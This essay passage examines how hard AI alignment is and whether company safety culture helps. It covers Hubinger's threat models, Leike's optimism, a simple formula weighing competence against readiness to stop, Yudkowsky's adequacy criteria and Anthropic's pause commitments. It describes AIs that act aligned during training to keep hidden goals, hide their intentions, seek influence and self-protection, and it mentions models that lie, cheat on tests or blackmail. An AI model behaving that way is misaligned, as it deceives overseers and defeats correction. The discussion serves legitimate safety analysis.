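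In early 2026 one researcher tried to quantify the scale of difficulty in person-years of work, relying heavily on rough estimates from chatbots. By these estimates, making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took about three and a half million, and AI safety had received between 3,600 and 27,000. The researcher placed alignment between the steam engine and Apollo and guessed that people had done 10 to 20 percent of the work. But effort is a poor guide to difficulty near the hard end of the scale, since P versus NP had received only an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far.

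Even an easy problem can be dangerous if people get only one try. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769, and a critic of Olah's difficulty scale points out that he left out the brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed. He reportedly crashed it into a wall. The problem was easy by Olah's standards, but an engineer attempting it in 1765, knowing that any mistake would be fatal, would probably have died. Some readers replied that Olah's easier levels already assume that today's methods will keep working as AI improves, so nobody would face a single try. Steam engineers and the Apollo programme both had failures to learn from, so neither comparison settles whether AI developers will get only one try.

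Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late 2025 that the Apollo level was still very plausible. He writes that current models are mostly well aligned, and he expects developers to cope with any fault they can easily see in a model's behaviour. But he thinks developers haven't yet met the problems that made people expect alignment to be hard.

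Overseeing a system smarter than its overseers is hard to learn by trial and error. As long as people can read a record of what a model did and judge it, they can find a fault, change the training and check again. Once they can't reliably judge the record, they no longer know whether a change in training helped.

Developers also need a model to behave well for the right reasons, so that it keeps behaving well where nobody can check. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave rough probabilities for three ways this could go catastrophically wrong.

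| How misalignment could arise | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned AI by itself | 5–10% | Down to 1–5% |
| Training with rewards brings out a misaligned character that the model has learned to imitate | 10–15% | Developers have met only versions that are easy to detect |
| Heavy training on long projects produces an AI with lasting goals of its own | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers have barely encountered it |

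He expects misaligned characters to become harder to detect. A weak model does best at imitating fictional AIs, which misbehave in crude ways such as blackmail. A much more capable model might do better by imitating what it predicts a real superintelligence would do, including hiding its intentions.

Companies would pay a great deal for an AI that could run a business for years, but training one is dangerous. The training rewards the AI for gaining money and influence and for protecting itself, because these help with almost any long project. If the AI ends up with lasting goals, it has a reason to act aligned during training so that nobody changes them. From then on it earns its rewards whatever its goals are, so the training no longer corrects them.

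Developers would then need what Hubinger calls "one-shotting alignment", which means using a training process they can trust in advance, since they can't tell from the finished model whether it worked. He expects the best evidence to come from testing the process on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned in a known way. Sandia's engineers also relied on laboratory tests, but they knew that a capacitor would melt at the same temperature in a crash as in the laboratory. Nobody knows whether a model that became misaligned by accident would respond to training as a deliberately misaligned one does.

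### The optimists of early 2026

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was nervous in early 2025, when some models trained heavily with rewards were lying and cheating on tests. By January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes the company's best overall measure of alignment, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better on it than those from May, and fairly simple changes to the training were enough to produce the improvement.

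Leike thinks people won't have to align superhuman AI directly. In his view, they need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and they can check its work because it is in their own field. A commenter objected that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes throughout the research.

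According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no new model will be far enough ahead of the others to take over. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

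The optimists had good evidence, since newer models were behaving better on the best available measures, even though many people had feared that heavier training with rewards would produce determined deceivers. But Leike himself describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models were doing. The break-ins of the following summer and AISI's December findings on monitoring have made his optimism harder to share. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, is more cautious and has held up better. It argues that alignment was improving as models became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

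### Applying knowledge and stopping without it

Safety culture can help people apply what they know and stop when they don't know enough. NASA's engineers knew how to convert pound-seconds into newton-seconds, so better habits would probably have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter. Peurifoy likewise spent years trying to get officials to use a solution that already existed. The designers of Castle Bravo, by contrast, were missing a fact about lithium-7. They could have worked more carefully and still got the wrong yield, unless someone had doubted the model itself.

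A simple formula illustrates how the value of each job depends on what people can learn in advance. Let *K* be the chance that the evidence available before the critical attempt is enough to show developers how to succeed. Let *c* be the chance that the developer applies that evidence correctly, and *h* the chance that it stops if the evidence is not enough. Then

P(no catastrophe) = *K*·*c* + (1 − *K*)·*h*.

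The table starts from *c* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.1 and improves one of them at a time. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| | *K* = 0.9 | *K* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Applies knowledge better (*c* = 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Readier to stop (*h* = 0.5) | 0.59 | 0.51 |

If *K* is 0.9, applying knowledge better adds 0.27 to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and being readier to stop adds only 0.04. If *K* is 0.1, the same improvements add 0.03 and 0.36. A company could therefore become far more competent at applying knowledge and, if *K* is low, barely improve its chance of avoiding catastrophe.

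Disagreements about safety culture are often disagreements about *K*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, an "operational excellence theory of alignment", in which AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. The theory is reasonable if *K* is high, but Hubinger's reasons for worry are mostly reasons to think *K* might not be high.

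Stopping helps only if nobody else goes ahead and causes the same catastrophe. If *r* is the chance that rivals stop too, the second term becomes (1 − *K*)·*h*·*r*. With *K* and *r* both at 0.1, the gain from being readier to stop falls from 0.36 to 0.036, hardly more than the 0.03 from applying knowledge better. A small improvement in *h* helps more than an equal improvement in *c* only if *K* is below *r*/(1 + *r*). That threshold is 0.5 if rivals are certain to stop and about 0.09 if the chance that they stop is one in ten.

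The formula leaves out a great deal. It treats *K* as fixed, although research can raise it and a pause gives people time for research. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. According to Transformer, he has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. The formula also omits luck, since an AI might turn out well even if its developers had no good reason to expect it to.

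The formula has no penalty for stopping unnecessarily, which Wildavsky would have considered a serious omission. It also covers only one attempt. A developer with a 90 percent chance of surviving each of ten attempts in a row would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving them all. *c*, *h* and *r* also affect each other. Stopping publicly may persuade a company's rivals to stop, and taking pride in its competence may make a company less willing to stop. The developer also doesn't know *K*, so it has to decide whether to stop without being sure that it needs to.

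### Being ready to stop

In 2023, Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, examined plans like Leike's, in which developers use each generation of AI to help align the next. He called this approach "carefully bootstrapped alignment". Before every step, someone has to ask whether the next system is safe to run, and the company has to be genuinely prepared to pause indefinitely. Arnold thought that everyone with any power at the company, including the leading engineers, would have to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

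Many of the obstacles he described are mundane. Managers find it awkward to leave people with nothing to do, and if they tell staff to find something useful, some will keep making the AI more capable. Employees who don't know what a pause would mean for them may fear for their jobs and press for work to resume. Those who think the pause is a mistake can quit and do the same work elsewhere. An indefinite pause is much harder to order than a halt to landings on an aircraft carrier, and managers would need to decide beforehand what everyone will do during it.

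Knowing about a danger doesn't keep people careful either. One reader of Arnold's post, whose wife had worked in a high-security laboratory with COVID and other viruses, wrote that staff had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam, but still put off replacing the filters and batteries in their protective suits, apparently because nothing bad had happened so far. This story is second-hand, but it resembles the shortcuts at Minot.

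Arnold also worried that building a safety culture might take too long. An American group of five hospitals reported a large fall in serious safety events, but the fall took about eight years, and he wasn't sure he believed the report. He thought reliability had to be among an AI company's top three priorities, but the people he spoke to at the companies seemed to put it in their top seven. If Christiano is right about how soon superhuman AI could arrive, a company starting now may have far less time than the hospitals did.

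Another reader suggested learning from companies that design computer chips and self-driving cars, since they have to make new things work rather than run familiar ones. These companies often have a separate testing team, sometimes larger than the design team, and reward it for finding important faults. An AI company could copy this fairly quickly. Doing so would mostly help the company apply what it already knows, though a good testing team might also discover something important that nobody understands.

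*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 and MIRI published in 2022, sets a much higher standard.

| Dimension | What Yudkowsky considers adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Closure | Everyone agrees to keep the research secret, and people learn only what they need to know |
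| Operational security | Even a major government could not quietly steal the AI without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their other good ideas |
| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited influence over the project |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

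A two-year lead would let a project stop for a while without depending on its rivals. Today's competing developers have nothing like it.

Yudkowsky thought alignment mindset was the hardest of the six to obtain, because people who lack it tend not to realize what they are missing. A leader with only an ordinary level of worry can't easily tell a deep safety measure from a shallow one, which is a serious problem for any company trying to judge its own culture. Yudkowsky wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust either him or Nate Soares, although he didn't rule out one led by Christiano. This solution is less persuasive than his account of the problem, because an organization can't do much with a standard that only two or three people are qualified to apply.

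Some of Yudkowsky's requirements are easier to use. He wanted a project to write down the assumptions behind its alignment work and keep checking whether they were true. Anthropic's bumpers essay did the first part in 2025 when it stated its assumption about unwritten reasoning. AISI's tests have since undermined that assumption. Under Yudkowsky's rule, somebody would be responsible for noticing this and changing the plan.

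His demand for secrecy is more questionable. Secrecy would make it harder for a careless rival to copy a dangerous AI, but it has also kept people from learning about nuclear accidents. A company could keep its methods secret and still publish its failures, though the two are not always easy to separate.

### When rivals carry on

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

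The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It does not commit to delay in a close race where some competitors are careless, and says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

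Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This may be right, but if every company waits for the others, nobody will stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Anthropic's policy suggests a slightly easier problem, since the company is willing to hold back if it can be confident that the others will too. For that, it would need a reliable way to check what they are doing.

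In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no means of slowing down together. Within nine hours in September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

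AI companies still had reasons to race after agreeing in principle. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it continued its safety efforts.

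Regulation could make it less costly for a company to be careful. A reader of Arnold's post predicted that most organizations with a strong culture of responsibility would turn out to answer to government regulators. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies won't build it without regulation. Transformer reports that he estimates companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. In December 2026, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

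Companies sometimes stop work on their own. OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced it to pause training, according to Axios. In each case, the company could cite a failed test or an accident. If alignment is as hard as Hubinger fears, a company might have to stop work on a model that was passing its tests, because its researchers had good reason to distrust those tests.

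### The danger of false confidence

A good safety culture can make a company's dangerous project look acceptable. Talented people who would otherwise have stayed away may join it, politicians may see less need to intervene, and staff may take their careful procedures as evidence that they understand the AI. These effects matter mainly because careful procedures may not be enough for the project to succeed.

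If they aren't enough, a small loss of caution can cancel the benefit. With *K* at 0.1, and assuming rivals also stop, raising *c* from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.03 to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If that improvement also makes people so confident that *h* falls from 0.1 to about 0.07, the gain disappears. With *K* at 0.9, raising *c* by the same amount adds 0.27, and even a company that never stopped would lose only 0.01.

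Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recognizes part of this danger. In the worst of the scenarios it describes, nobody can control an AI much more capable than humans. Anthropic warned that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI existed, and promised to "sound the alarm" if it found evidence for the worst case. A commenter on the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* replied that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two ostensibly safety-minded companies, were speeding up the race by competing with each other. The commenter thought that even if the really pessimistic scenario had only about a one in three chance of being true, that was a high risk to be accelerating towards.

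People who favor building a better culture can reply that only a careful organization would discover how little it knows. Sandia had a department whose job was to look for such gaps, which is why its engineers found out that charred circuit boards conduct electricity. Yudkowsky's observation that people don't notice when they lack the right mindset also supports this reply. If everyone who worried about alignment refused to work at AI companies, the decision whether to stop would be left to the people least likely to stop.

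This answer works well when ignorance leaves evidence behind, such as a burned circuit board or a record of a break-in. It is less convincing for an AI that behaves well until it can win. Noticing a problem is also not enough. David Sencer saw that opening the Apollo capsule at sea violated the whole idea of containment, but he accepted it for the first mission.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. This rule is a sensible protection against false confidence, provided someone outside the company can judge the evidence. METR's reviewers judged some of it in October 2026 and found it far from adequate. Under the company's policy, outside reviewers may publish such disagreements, but Anthropic still decides whether to continue.
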